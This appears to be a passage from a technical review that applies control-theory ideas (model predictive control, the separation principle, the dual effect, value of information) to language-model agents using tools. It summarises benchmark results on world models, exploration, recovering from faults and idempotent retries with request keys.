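Suppose a room is at 63°F and should be at 65°F. The model predicts that the room will warm by 3°F in each ten-minute period with the furnace on and cool by 2°F in each period with it off. With a horizon of three periods, the agent compares eight on/off sequences and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from 65°F, measured at the end of each period. That sequence is on, off, on, which should take the room to 66°F, 64°F and 67°F, for a sum of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

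The controller turns the furnace on for one period, but someone opens a window, and the room ends up at 62°F instead of 66°F. The controller then discards its old plan, which would have turned the furnace off and let the room cool to 60°F. It compares the eight sequences again from 62°F and keeps the furnace on.

A simple thermostat would have produced the same actions here. Prediction is more useful for actions that make things worse at first, such as taking a server offline for a minute to repair its disk.

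MPC needs a model that is accurate enough over the horizon, a cost function that can score any predicted outcome, and a set of actions that a computer can search. With two possible actions at each of three steps, the computer can check all eight sequences. A throttle has infinitely many settings, but a small change in the throttle makes a small change in the cost, so an optimiser can improve a sequence gradually.

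### Language models in place of equations

An agent that works through text usually has no equations for its environment and no cost function. Developers have used language models in place of both, and also to propose the actions to compare. A *world model* is a component that predicts how the environment will respond to a given action.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, adapt a form of MPC called *model predictive path integral* control. The original method makes many random variations on a sequence of commands, predicts the cost of each, and combines them into an average that favours the cheap ones. That works for steering angles, but nobody can average "open the fridge" and "go to the sink". Their agent therefore does the following at each step:

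1. A language model proposes up to eight actions.
2. A world model, also a language model, predicts the text that the environment would return after each one.
3. An evaluator scores each predicted result from 0 to 100 for progress and risk. Lower is better.
4. A formula turns each cost C into a weight proportional to exp(−C/λ), with λ set to 10. If there are two actions with costs of 10 and 40, they get weights of 95% and 5%.
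5. A final model call uses the predictions and weights to pick an action or write a new one. The harness runs it, and the process starts again.

The agent also saves lessons from earlier steps and tasks, and retrieves them when it proposes actions, predicts results and makes the final choice.

| Solved in one attempt (%) | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, new method | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, new method |
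|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.1 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.9 | 28.4 | 34.4 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8 | 64.9 | 52.2 | 56.7 |

ScienceWorld is a text game about simple science experiments. The gains on ALFWorld are large, but most of them don't come from comparing alternative actions, the central idea of MPC. Gemma still solved 60.4% of the ALFWorld tasks when it could propose only one action per step, and considering eight actions added 5.3 points. The saved lessons explain some of the rest, since the score without them was 56.7%. That is still far above ReAct's 20.1%, perhaps because the agent reviews the likely result of an action before taking it, or because it makes more model calls with different prompts. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The method is also slow, taking 6.72 seconds per step compared with ReAct's 0.51.

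In control terms, this is model predictive control (MPC) with a horizon of one step. The evaluator has to use a single predicted result to estimate how well the rest of the task will go.

Lu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the agent's choice can be, on average, than the best possible action. It is the sum of four terms:

- how much worse the best proposed action is than the best possible one
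- how much worse the final choice is than the weighted average of the proposals
- twice the largest error in the scores
- λ ln N, where N is the number of proposals

With eight proposals, the last term alone is about 21 points on the 100-point scale. If the scores can be off by 10 points, the third term adds another 20. The limit is therefore too loose to guarantee much, but it separates the ways such an agent can go wrong.

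### How prediction errors add up

An agent that plans more than one step ahead must base later predictions on earlier ones. Suppose its world model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps. The model then gets every step right in 81% of two-step forecasts, 0.9⁵ = 59% of five-step forecasts, and 35% of ten-step forecasts. An agent that carries out a five-step plan without checking the results along the way has a 41% chance of running into something it did not predict, after which its remaining steps may no longer make sense.

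Replanning after every step leaves each prediction about the next action with a 90% chance of being right, so over five steps the agent still has a 41% chance of making at least one wrong prediction. But it sees the result of each action and bases its next prediction on that result. An error therefore leads to one badly chosen action instead of affecting the rest of the plan, as long as the agent notices the error and can recover from the action.

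Real errors are not independent, because once a model predicts a wrong state, the rest of its forecast builds on that state and is likely to get worse. This does not change the 59%, which counts only forecasts with no errors, but a forecast with an error can end up far from the true state.

Errors can also share a cause. Suppose a model predicts the effects of nine tools out of ten perfectly and is always wrong about the tenth. If each task uses a single tool, and each tool is equally likely, 90% of the model's five-step forecasts will be right, compared with 59% if errors at each step were independent. But replanning won't help with the other 10%, because the model will make the same mistake from every new state. For example, an agent that wrongly expects a restart to free up disk space may keep restarting the server.

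*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of predictions in ALFWorld by comparing the facts in predicted states with those in the real ones. Accuracy fell as the forecasts got longer. The agent's success rate rose as it looked further ahead, up to three steps, and then fell. A short forecast can miss later problems, but a long one is more likely to contain an error, so how far ahead the agent should look depends on the accuracy of the world model as well as the length of the task.

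### Letting the agent choose how far to look

A fixed planning horizon wastes effort on easy steps. Liu and colleagues let the agent choose at every step how far to look ahead, if at all. In the trained version of their system, a small addition to the language model predicts how far to look. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for finishing the task and subtracts a penalty for each imagined step.

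With Qwen3-8B, this agent solved 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 70.7% for the same model trained only to imitate expert runs. It also did better than agents with a fixed horizon and used less text. Without the reinforcement learning, it solved only 71.4%. That stage trains the agent to choose both actions and horizons, so the 17-point gain can't all be credited to better-chosen horizons.

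*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide on each turn whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act without a plan. Each plan lists the next actions and the state the model expects after each. The tasks involve mathematics, science, data tables and web research.

Reinforcement learning made the average plan 22.8% longer, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2 percentage points. After training, around 70% of turns had a one-step plan and only about 15% had a longer one, up from 5%. For web research, the team had cut the plans in the training data to two steps at most because the results were so uncertain.

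Being able to skip planning reduced reasoning text by about 10%. The benefit of writing explicit plans is less clear. Before reinforcement learning, the planning model scored 66.6%, compared with 65.3% for one trained on ordinary reasoning, and it wrote more text. After reinforcement learning on a smaller model, the gap was wider (56.2% against 47.6%), and the planning version used a third less text, but it had also received supervised training that the other version had not. When both kinds of model received supervised training from the same teacher, explicit plans and self-regulation added between 1.2 and 3.5 points.

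### When predictions do harm

An agent can ignore a prediction, use it well or be misled by it. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent no predictions, noisy predictions or perfect ones, and measured how often its actions matched those in a reference run. The agent matched the reference run more often with perfect predictions than with none, and least often with noisy ones.

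WorldEvolver tries to improve a world model's predictions and withhold the bad ones. The agent drafts an action, and the world model predicts its result using records of similar past actions. After a wrong prediction, a language model compares it with what happened and writes a rule for next time, which could correct repeated mistakes that replanning alone does not fix. The agent receives a prediction only if the world model assigned a high enough average probability to the words in it. The agent then chooses its action again.

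| Solved in at least one of five attempts (%) | No predictions | Imagine-then-Plan | WorldEvolver, unfiltered | WorldEvolver, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 23.9 | 25.4 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 44.4 | 34.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6 | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

For GPT-5.4-mini, unfiltered predictions lowered the success rate on both benchmarks. Filtering them recovered all of the loss on ALFWorld but only about a third of it on ScienceWorld, and neither final success rate was clearly different from the rate without a world model. The weaker Gemma model gained more, perhaps because the predictions gave it more new information.

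Imagine-then-Plan did much worse here than in its own paper, where the untrained version raised Qwen3-8B's score on ALFWorld from 19.3% to 41.4%. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained their world model on runs from the same environments, whereas in this comparison the model that chose the actions also made the predictions. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, WorldEvolver solved fewer ALFWorld tasks than plain ReAct with two of the three models.

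Better predictions did not reliably produce better decisions. With Gemma-4-26B, WorldEvolver raised the share of exactly correct predictions in ALFWorld from 3.6% to 52.9%, but the ReAct agent's success rate rose by only about two points. In ScienceWorld, erasing the system's memory between runs cut exact predictions from 51.6% to 20.7%, while erasing it between tasks lowered success by only about one point. A wrong prediction does no harm if the agent would have chosen the same action with a correct one, or if it can correct the mistake afterwards.

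### Where the comparison with MPC weakens

An optimiser can improve a throttle setting by making small changes and checking whether the result improves. An agent can't search for better actions this way, because similar commands can have very different effects. Changing one character can turn a harmless command into a disastrous one. The agent can therefore compare only the actions that a language model proposes. If the right repair isn't among them, the agent will miss it even with perfect predictions and scores, unless the final model call produces it independently.

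In MPC, an engineer writes the cost function separately from the controller's predictions. In these agents, a language model scores outcomes predicted by a language model, often the same one. If one model does both, an error about a tool can affect the proposal, the prediction and the score. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested a method of this kind called Tree of Thoughts, in which the model extends several partial plans, scores them itself and keeps the best two. It used about 22 times as much text as a plain prompt and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

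A separate judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Oota and colleagues had a different model rate the quality of each plan before the agent carried it out, and the ratings barely correlated with success. The highest correlation in any set of ALFWorld runs was 0.18.

Training can tie the scores to real outcomes. In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to write a forecast and an estimated probability of success, q, before each action. Training only on examples in this format produced plausible forecasts with little connection to what happened next. They therefore used an earlier training stage to teach the model to predict from a large collection of agent runs, and later rewarded it for accurate probabilities. The reward was I − (q − I)², where I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent fails, an estimate of 90% loses 0.81,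 while an estimate of 50% loses 0.25. This penalizes overconfidence, but the model can learn from the reward only on tasks whose outcome somebody can check.

The last difference is that many actions can't be undone. The search method that did so well in Oota and colleagues' tests relied on resetting the environment before each new plan. A programming agent can do something similar by trying three fixes on three copies of the code. But an agent can't try another option after it has sent an email or deleted a customer's only backup, so it has to predict the results before it acts.

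Replanning doesn't remove this risk, because it begins only after the first action. In the web-service example, a repair with a 90% chance of working still loses a point on average, so an agent whose predictions are only that reliable does better to hand over to a human.

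## Can estimating the state be kept separate from deciding what to do?

In one well-understood case, an engineer can design the state estimator and the part that chooses actions separately without making the system perform any worse. Tool-using agents fall outside that case, mainly because they have to act to observe.

### The separation principle

The case is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) problem. It combines the Kalman filter's assumptions with a cost that grows with the square of the distance from the goal and of the effort used. If the state is a single number x, then

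next x = Ax + Bu + w
reading = Cx + v,

where u is the action, w and v are random errors, and A, B and C are known numbers.

If the controller could measure x exactly, the best action would be u = Kx, where K follows from A, B and the costs. Under the *separation principle*, when the controller has only noisy readings, the best action is u = Kx̂, where x̂ is the Kalman filter's estimate of x. K is the same in both cases, so an engineer can calculate K without knowing how noisy the sensor is and build the filter without knowing the goal. *Certainty equivalence* means acting on an estimate as if it were the true state, and it is optimal in the LQG problem.

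Estimation can be kept separate from the decision partly because the cost is quadratic. Suppose a robot at position x moves by u to try to reach position 0, and the cost is the square of its final position, (x + u)². If its estimate of x is x̂, with variance P, the expected cost is (x̂ + u)² + P. Uncertainty adds P to the expected cost of every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

The separation also works because actions don't affect the accuracy of later estimates. Corva (2026) gives a small example in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. An agent starts at position 0, with a variance of 1 in its position estimate, and can stay there or move to 2. Either way, random disturbances raise the variance to 2. If the sensor's noise variance is always 1, the next reading cuts the estimate's variance to 2/3 whether the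 agent moved or not.

Now suppose the sensor gets noisier farther from 0, with a noise variance of 1 + x². An agent that stays at 0 ends up with an estimate whose variance is 2/3, while one that moves to 2 ends up with a variance of 10/7. Staying provides about three times as much information, so the agent can no longer choose where to go without considering what it will learn there.

### The dual effect

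The control theorist Feldbaum observed that a controller facing an uncertain process has to both steer it towards the goal and probe it to improve later steering. In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse made this precise by defining actions as having a *dual effect* if they influence both the state and how accurately the controller will know it.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence can be optimal even when actions affect the accuracy of the state estimate, which is called a dual effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse had argued that it is optimal exactly when there is no dual effect, but Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in half of the proof.

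Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, show how this can happen. In their model, the agent takes an action u and gets a reading of θu plus noise, where θ is an unknown number. If the variance of the agent's estimate of θ is 1, an action of 0 leaves it at 1, an action of 1 cuts it to 1/2, and an action of 3 cuts it to 1/10. Larger actions always reduce the variance more. But suppose the agent's future costs depend only on how far the variance exceeds some threshold. Once the variance is below that threshold, reducing it further doesn't lower those costs, so the agent can ignore the dual effect.

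A tool-using agent nearly always has a dual effect. It usually has to call a tool to observe anything, whereas a speedometer works whatever the driver does with the throttle. Each call takes time and money that the agent could have spent on the task. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) applies a distinction that the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio drew in 1994 between *pragmatic* actions, which advance the task, and *epistemic* actions, which improve the information for deciding what to do. For example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube to look at its other side is an epistemic action, because it makes the next move easier to choose without bringing the cube any closer to being solved.

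Many tool calls both change a system and provide information about its state. If an agent clears the disk and the service stays down, the failed repair is evidence that the database has crashed. The main exception would be an agent whose harness sends it the same kind of full status report after every action.

### What another reading is worth

Suppose the web-service agent has run one diagnostic, which named the disk, so its belief that the disk is full is 0.85. A certainty-equivalent agent treats the disk as full, expects 10 points for clearing it, and does so. Its options are actually worth the following:

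| Plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Clear the disk now | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 |
| Hand over to a human now | 0 |
| Run one more independent diagnostic, clear the disk if it agrees, and hand over if it doesn't | −1 + 0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 ≈ +4.0 |

In the last row, 0.7225 is the probability that the disk is full and the second diagnostic indicates this (0.85 × 0.85), and 0.0225 is the probability that the database has crashed but the second diagnostic wrongly indicates a full disk (0.15 × 0.15). In the remaining 25.5% of cases, the two results conflict, the belief returns to 0.5, and the agent hands over.

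Certainty equivalence fails here for two reasons. First, the loss isn't quadratic, so the 15% chance of being wrong matters a great deal to the choice. Second, certainty equivalence ignores the value of taking another reading before acting. An agent that accounted for the 15% chance but never considered testing would hand over and score 0, missing the 4 points available from another reading.

The agent could do even better by continuing to test. If it has an unlimited supply of independent diagnostics, its best plan is to test until the results have pointed to one fault three more times than the other. Starting from a belief of 0.85, this plan takes 3.2 further diagnostics on average and is worth about +6.2.

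A reading has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the second diagnostic only reread the same log, the agent would lose 1 point and handing over would still be its best choice. The value of a reading also depends on how much harm a wrong repair would do. On a test server where a wrong repair did no harm, clearing the disk at once would have an expected score of 8.5 points. One more diagnostic could at most make the two faults equally likely, so it would never make a different repair the better choice, and running it would lower the expected score to 7.5.

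### When acting on the best estimate fails badly

The web-service example involves a single decision, so the loss from ignoring the dual effect is limited. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, asked whether the loss can keep growing over a long task.

One variant of the LQG problem changes only the reading, which becomes uCx plus noise, so the action u multiplies the signal Cx. A large action gives a clear reading, and an action of 0 gives only noise.

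This can leave a certainty-equivalent controller stuck with a poor estimate. If its estimate x̂ is close to 0, its action Kx̂ is also close to 0, so the next reading contains almost no information. Meanwhile, random disturbances keep moving the true state. Unless the readings are informative enough, the estimate shrinks further and the controller ends up acting with almost no information about the true state.

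How informative they need to be depends on the number

q = A²K²C²Σ² / σ²,

where Σ is the variance of the state when the controller learns nothing from its readings, and σ² is the variance of the sensor noise. Near 0, the expected square of the estimate changes by a factor of about D² + q at each step, where D = A + BK. If this factor is below 1, the controller gradually loses its useful feedback.

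Maynard-Zhang and colleagues compared certainty equivalence and the best possible policy with the best open-loop plan. They proved that there are three regimes:

| Strength of information | Advantage of the best policy over open loop | Advantage of certainty equivalence over open loop |
|---|---|---|
| Low (q below q₁) | At most a constant | At most a constant |
| Middle (q between q₂ and q₃) | Grows in proportion to the length of the task | At most a constant |
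| High (q above q₄) | Grows in proportion to the length of the task | Grows in proportion to the length of the task |

The middle regime runs from q₂ = (1 − A²)(1 − D²) / (2(1 − AD)) to q₃ = 1 − D². With A = 0.9 and D = 0.5, that is from about 0.13 to 0.75, while the high regime starts at about 3.3. The theorems don't cover the gaps between the regimes.

To prove the result for the middle regime, Maynard-Zhang and colleagues built a policy that probes occasionally. It normally takes the certainty-equivalent action, but adds a fixed-size push when the estimate is close to 0, the uncertainty is near its maximum, and it has not probed recently. The push incurs a penalty, but it produces a clear reading and can move the estimate away from 0. The controller's ordinary actions are then large enough to be informative for a while.

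The result rules out any general guarantee that the loss from acting on the best estimate stays within a fixed limit, however long the task. It also shows a failure that language-model agents could share, in which an agent that believes nothing needs doing does nothing, and so never finds out that it was wrong.

The theory doesn't show how often this happens to such agents. The proofs cover a state that is a single number, with known equations and a quadratic cost. Nobody can calculate q for a web server, so we can't tell which regime an agent repairing one is in. These agents also usually have tools that read the state without disturbing it, whereas the controller in the model can learn only by acting on the system. In the low regime, even the best possible probing gains almost nothing, so the theory gives no general reason to check the state more often.

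### Do agents look before they act?

The clearest sign that agents look too little comes from *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 47 tasks in seven simulated apps, including a shop, a messaging service and a stock-trading app. The apps had over 150 tools, many of which depended on one another. About 150 other tools did simple, independent jobs such as unit conversion.

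The most widespread failure was what Li and colleagues call the *clean-slate bias*, in which an agent assumes that the environment starts empty or in its default state. In one example, a shopping cart already contained a banana. The agent added the items the user wanted and checked out without looking in the cart, so it bought the banana too.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.3% of the tasks, while three human volunteers averaged 93.6% using the same interface. The volunteers made about as many tool calls per task as the model (10.6 against 10.9), so more frequent checking doesn't explain their higher success rate. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

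*ACCORD* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much this kind of mistake matters. The agent had acted before getting information it needed in 8 of 30 sampled failures on ALFWorld and 11 of 30 on AppWorld.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) made looking further an explicit choice that used energy. Its agents had to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door. They could see only a 5 × 5 window, with up to 20% of the cells misread, but could choose to scan a wider area or reveal hidden cells. Hazards spread, the rules shifted every 25 steps, and the game moved the agent to another cell every 50 steps.

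The best success rates were 50% on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. The four stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then almost stopped, even though the environment kept changing. Qwen3, running without reasoning, used its energy to try unknown tiles instead and won only 1 of 150 games.

This shows when agents scan, but not whether they scan too little. GPT-5 mini did the most scanning early on and needed the fewest steps in the games it won. Yet it won 34% of games on the smallest grid, compared with 48% to 50% for the other three strong models. With 50 games per grid size, that gap could be due to chance. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also didn't calculate the best possible policy, so we can't tell how much scanning would have been right.

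In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) calculated how looking affects the chance of success in an experiment where looking can do harm. The agents read records about a past event, then travel back in time once and change something. Under one rule, whatever they have read stays true. In one story, a dance needs a golden dragon head that was probably left behind, and the agent can go back and load it onto the van. If the agent first looks at a photo and sees the head still on its stand, it can no longer load it. Looking at the photo cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

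| Stories with a harmful record | Agent read the harmful record | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| Best possible policy | 0% | 91% |

In other stories, the same four models read the record they needed 89% to 100% of the time. They gathered information well but often failed to consider the side effects of reading. Time travel is an artificial setting, but some real observations also have side effects. Opening a message can send a read receipt, and some laboratory tests use up the only sample.

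Looking also doesn't help if the agent ignores what it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put task solutions in the agents' environments. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld tasks, agents saw documentation for a command that would return the complete solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. An agent might reasonably refuse to use a leaked answer, so a lack of curiosity may not fully explain the low figure.

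### What prompting and training have achieved

Prompting can help a lot if the reminder comes at the right moment. Zhang added a sentence to the rules saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible. This removed about half of the harmful readings by the two Claude models and a third of GPT-6 Luna's. Putting the same reminder next to every record, including harmless ones, cut the rates of harmful readings to between 1% and 6%. The models still read the records they needed.

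Telling an agent when to stop looking works less well. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that keep querying a source after judging its results useless. Without intervention, no agent became more likely to leave the source as useless results accumulated. When the prompt stated the price of each call, one model answered almost every question regardless of the evidence it had, although its success rate rivalled that of an externally enforced stopping rule. For two small models, leaving did depend on the evidence when a harness disabled the failing tool after the agent had judged five results useless.

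Ordinary training can make agents explore less. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore three text environments without a task and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions the agents found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% before reinforcement learning that rewarded only finishing tasks, and 18.8% afterward. Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers did not train, found 89.5%.

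They then trained the small model on a mixture of tasks and free exploration, with a reward for discoveries. Its average success rate was 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. The rate rose to 79.5% when the agent could explore before receiving its task. But when another agent explored for only ten steps and passed on its notes, the agent doing the task did worse than it did without notes.

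### The case for separate modules

Estimation and decision can still be separate outside the LQG problem, even though certainty equivalence can fail there. The decision needs nothing from the history except the belief, so a separate estimator loses nothing if it passes on the whole belief. Any loss comes from passing on only the best guess, or from choosing actions without considering what they would reveal. In the web-service example, one program could calculate the 0.85 and another could use it, along with the diagnostic's accuracy and the scores, to choose the best plan.

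Separating state estimation from decision-making makes an agent easier to adapt. If a wrong repair becomes harmless, the belief stays at 0.85 and only the decision rule needs to change. The separation also makes failures easier to trace, since an engineer can check past records to see whether the estimator's 85% forecasts come true 85% of the time.

When one model both estimates the state and decides what to do, the cause of a bad action is much harder to find. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to look for it using classifiers on a model's internal activations. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved around a small grid it could see in full. In three failures they examined, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway.

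They also estimated how much value each action lost compared with the best action for the state the model seemed to believe it was in. This loss fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the classifiers then located the agent less accurately. Reasoning seems to have improved the model's decision rather than its estimate of the state. These measurements are indirect, because Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values from its actions, and the inferred values predicted only 45% of new actions after reasoning.

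Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) come closest to testing separate modules directly in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. They estimated the relevant probabilities outside the agent and gave them to Qwen3-8B, which then decided whether to look further or commit. In a simple game, one of three boxes held a prize, and checking a box reduced the final reward. The model followed the best policy in 94% of games when given the probabilities, compared with 23% without them. Much of this gap was inevitable, since optimal play requires knowing the probabilities. But with its reasoning turned off, the model followed the best policy in only 20% of games even when given the probabilities, so a good estimate is not enough by itself.

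In more realistic tasks, the separate estimate changed the agents' behaviour more than their scores. In one task, the agent answered factual questions and could search first, which reduced its reward. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and adjusted its stated confidence using past results, which cut the average error in that confidence from 0.618 to 0.029. The agent then searched more when the reduction in reward was small and less when it was large, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

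In the other task, the agent had to read a data file in an unknown format. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always tested the format before running its code, regardless of which step carried the larger penalty. An agent trained with estimates from a tiny separate model adjusted its behavior to the penalties and earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first agent.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to decide when to ask the user a question. The agent asks only if the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the burden of interrupting the user. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did as well as or better than the best hand-tuned rules.

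If nobody can supply the probabilities that a separate estimator needs, a developer can still borrow from the probing policy, which kept the ordinary controller and added one rule about when to look. For a shopping agent, the harness could block checkout until the agent has read the cart. Like the agent that always tested first, this rule doesn't weigh the drawbacks of looking against the harm of a mistake, so it suits cases where looking is easy and harmless and a mistake would be serious.

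## What does acting through tools require?

One bad command from a cruise controller does little harm. If a fault opens the throttle too far for a twentieth of a second, the car gains a little speed, the speedometer reading rises, and the next command closes the throttle slightly. The harm stays small because each command has a small effect, a new reading arrives before the next command, and a later command can push the other way.

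Many tool calls, such as reading a log or editing a file that has a backup, are just as forgiving. But an agent that pays a $1,200 invoice moves the whole sum in one step and may have no tool for getting the money back. If it deletes a database that has no backup, it can observe the loss but can't restore the data.

Motor commands are also usually safe to repeat because they are *idempotent*, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Opening a throttle to 6.5 degrees five times leaves it at 6.5 degrees, but paying $1,200 five times spends $6,000.

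### What a reliable call needs

Each tool call must be correct. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) counts a call as successful only if the agent picks the right tool, gives it the right arguments in a valid format, and gets the expected result. A harness can check the format, but it usually can't detect that a valid account number belongs to the wrong customer.

The call's preconditions must also still hold when it runs. An account that had enough money a minute ago may be empty now.

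The agent needs permission too, and checking each call separately may not be enough. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads logs containing a password-like key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they can leak the key. The paper's system checks the whole sequence before anything leaves the machine. In the team's own test, it stopped all 45 harmful sequences, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

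Finally, the agent needs to know what the call did, so it must check the environment as well as read the reply. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that even a correct final state can hide an extra irreversible action. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the balance is right, and only a record of every payment would show that the customer had temporarily paid twice.

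### When a call fails and changes nothing

In the simplest failure, the call never runs. The agent can then try again, use another tool, or stop and report the problem. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing benchmarks to control which of these responses is right. It also gives most tool calls a 40% chance of a random fault. Some faults prevent the call from running and return an error, while others let it run but corrupt the result.

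In tests of seven models on ten sets of tasks, the faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The exception came from a set of only 50 tasks, where chance could explain the difference.

The team then gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, recovery notes that listed substitute tools, rules for when to retry or hand over to a human, and estimates of how often earlier runs had recovered from each fault. On customer-service tasks with faults, the notes raised its success rate from 20.1% to 36.9%. Training the model on faulty tools instead raised it to 26.4%, and combining the training with the notes raised it to 40.8%. Without faults, the original model solved 64.3% of tasks.

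The substitutes and rules helped much more than the initial estimates did. The system also updated the estimates after each task using the benchmark's pass-or-fail result, which an agent doing real work would seldom have. The tests did not measure whether agents stopped when a task had become impossible.

General advice on recovering from errors may not help an agent. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected errors into tasks on a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and checked the resulting files and issues. In three comparisons with a neutral reminder, recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points. A revised version of the advice led to correct final states in 161 of 192 runs on new tasks, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. In earlier tests of that version, only GPT-4o mini benefited, because the stronger models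 already completed every recoverable task.

### When the agent cannot tell whether a call worked

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200, and the call times out. The request may never have arrived, it may still be running, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. The agent receives the same error in all three cases. The table shows how many payments result from each way the agent could respond, assuming that any check happens before a running request takes effect.

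| Agent's response | Request lost | Request still running | Only the reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check, and pay again if no payment appears | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the request with its original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is justified only if the service guarantees that the repeat cannot have a second effect, or the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot have one later. For example, a search that finds no record of a payment meets neither condition, because the payment may still go through.

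In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The instructions asked the agents to perform every action exactly once, and a ledger recorded what actually happened. The six strongest models almost always checked before retrying when only the reply was lost, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of those runs. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the original request was still in progress.

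Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem in general. A request may be lost, or it may take effect after a long delay. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must send a second request within some time T. If the request is instead delayed by more than T plus any lag in the records, the agent's checks up to time T give the same results as if it had been lost. The agent therefore sends a second request, and the original later takes effect as well.

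Waiting before checking on a request helps if the agent knows how long the request can keep running. In one test, requests took effect after 90 seconds. A harness that waited 60 seconds before checking produced exactly one effect in 43% of runs, and one that waited 120 seconds did so in 99%. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour produced exactly one effect in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

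Being able to check whether an action had gone through sometimes led to more duplicates. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up afterwards but that had no other protection against duplication, compared with 13% of actions that they couldn't look up. When they couldn't look up an action, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer, though a real operator might not.

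### Request keys

A *request key* makes it safe to retry a payment without finding out what happened to the earlier attempt. The agent or harness creates a unique label for the intended payment and sends it with every attempt. The service stores the label with the outcome and, if the same label arrives again, returns the stored outcome instead of making another payment. This makes the payment idempotent, which is why the last row of the table has one payment in every case.

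In Li's experiments, only two of the services' eleven non-idempotent actions accepted idempotency keys at first. Accepting keys for all eleven cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of runs with faults, without being told to. In the tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key the first time or changed it when they retried.

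A key has to identify one intended action. If the harness calculated the key only from the amount and recipient, a service would treat two legitimate $1,200 payments to the same recipient as one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also includes the agent, the type of action and a time window in the calculation. This separates payments made on different days, but a harness that recalculated the key in the next window would get a new one and could pay twice. Creating the key once and saving it before the first attempt is safer. The service must also store the key long enough to cover any retries. RetryBench, for example, assumes 24 hours.

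A model can be a poor choice for managing keys. Liu, Liu and Lu gave GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, the correct key and an invalid one. Luna retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one a "candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. Ordinary code in the harness could attach the saved key to every retry, so the model wouldn't have to choose.

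### Half-finished changes

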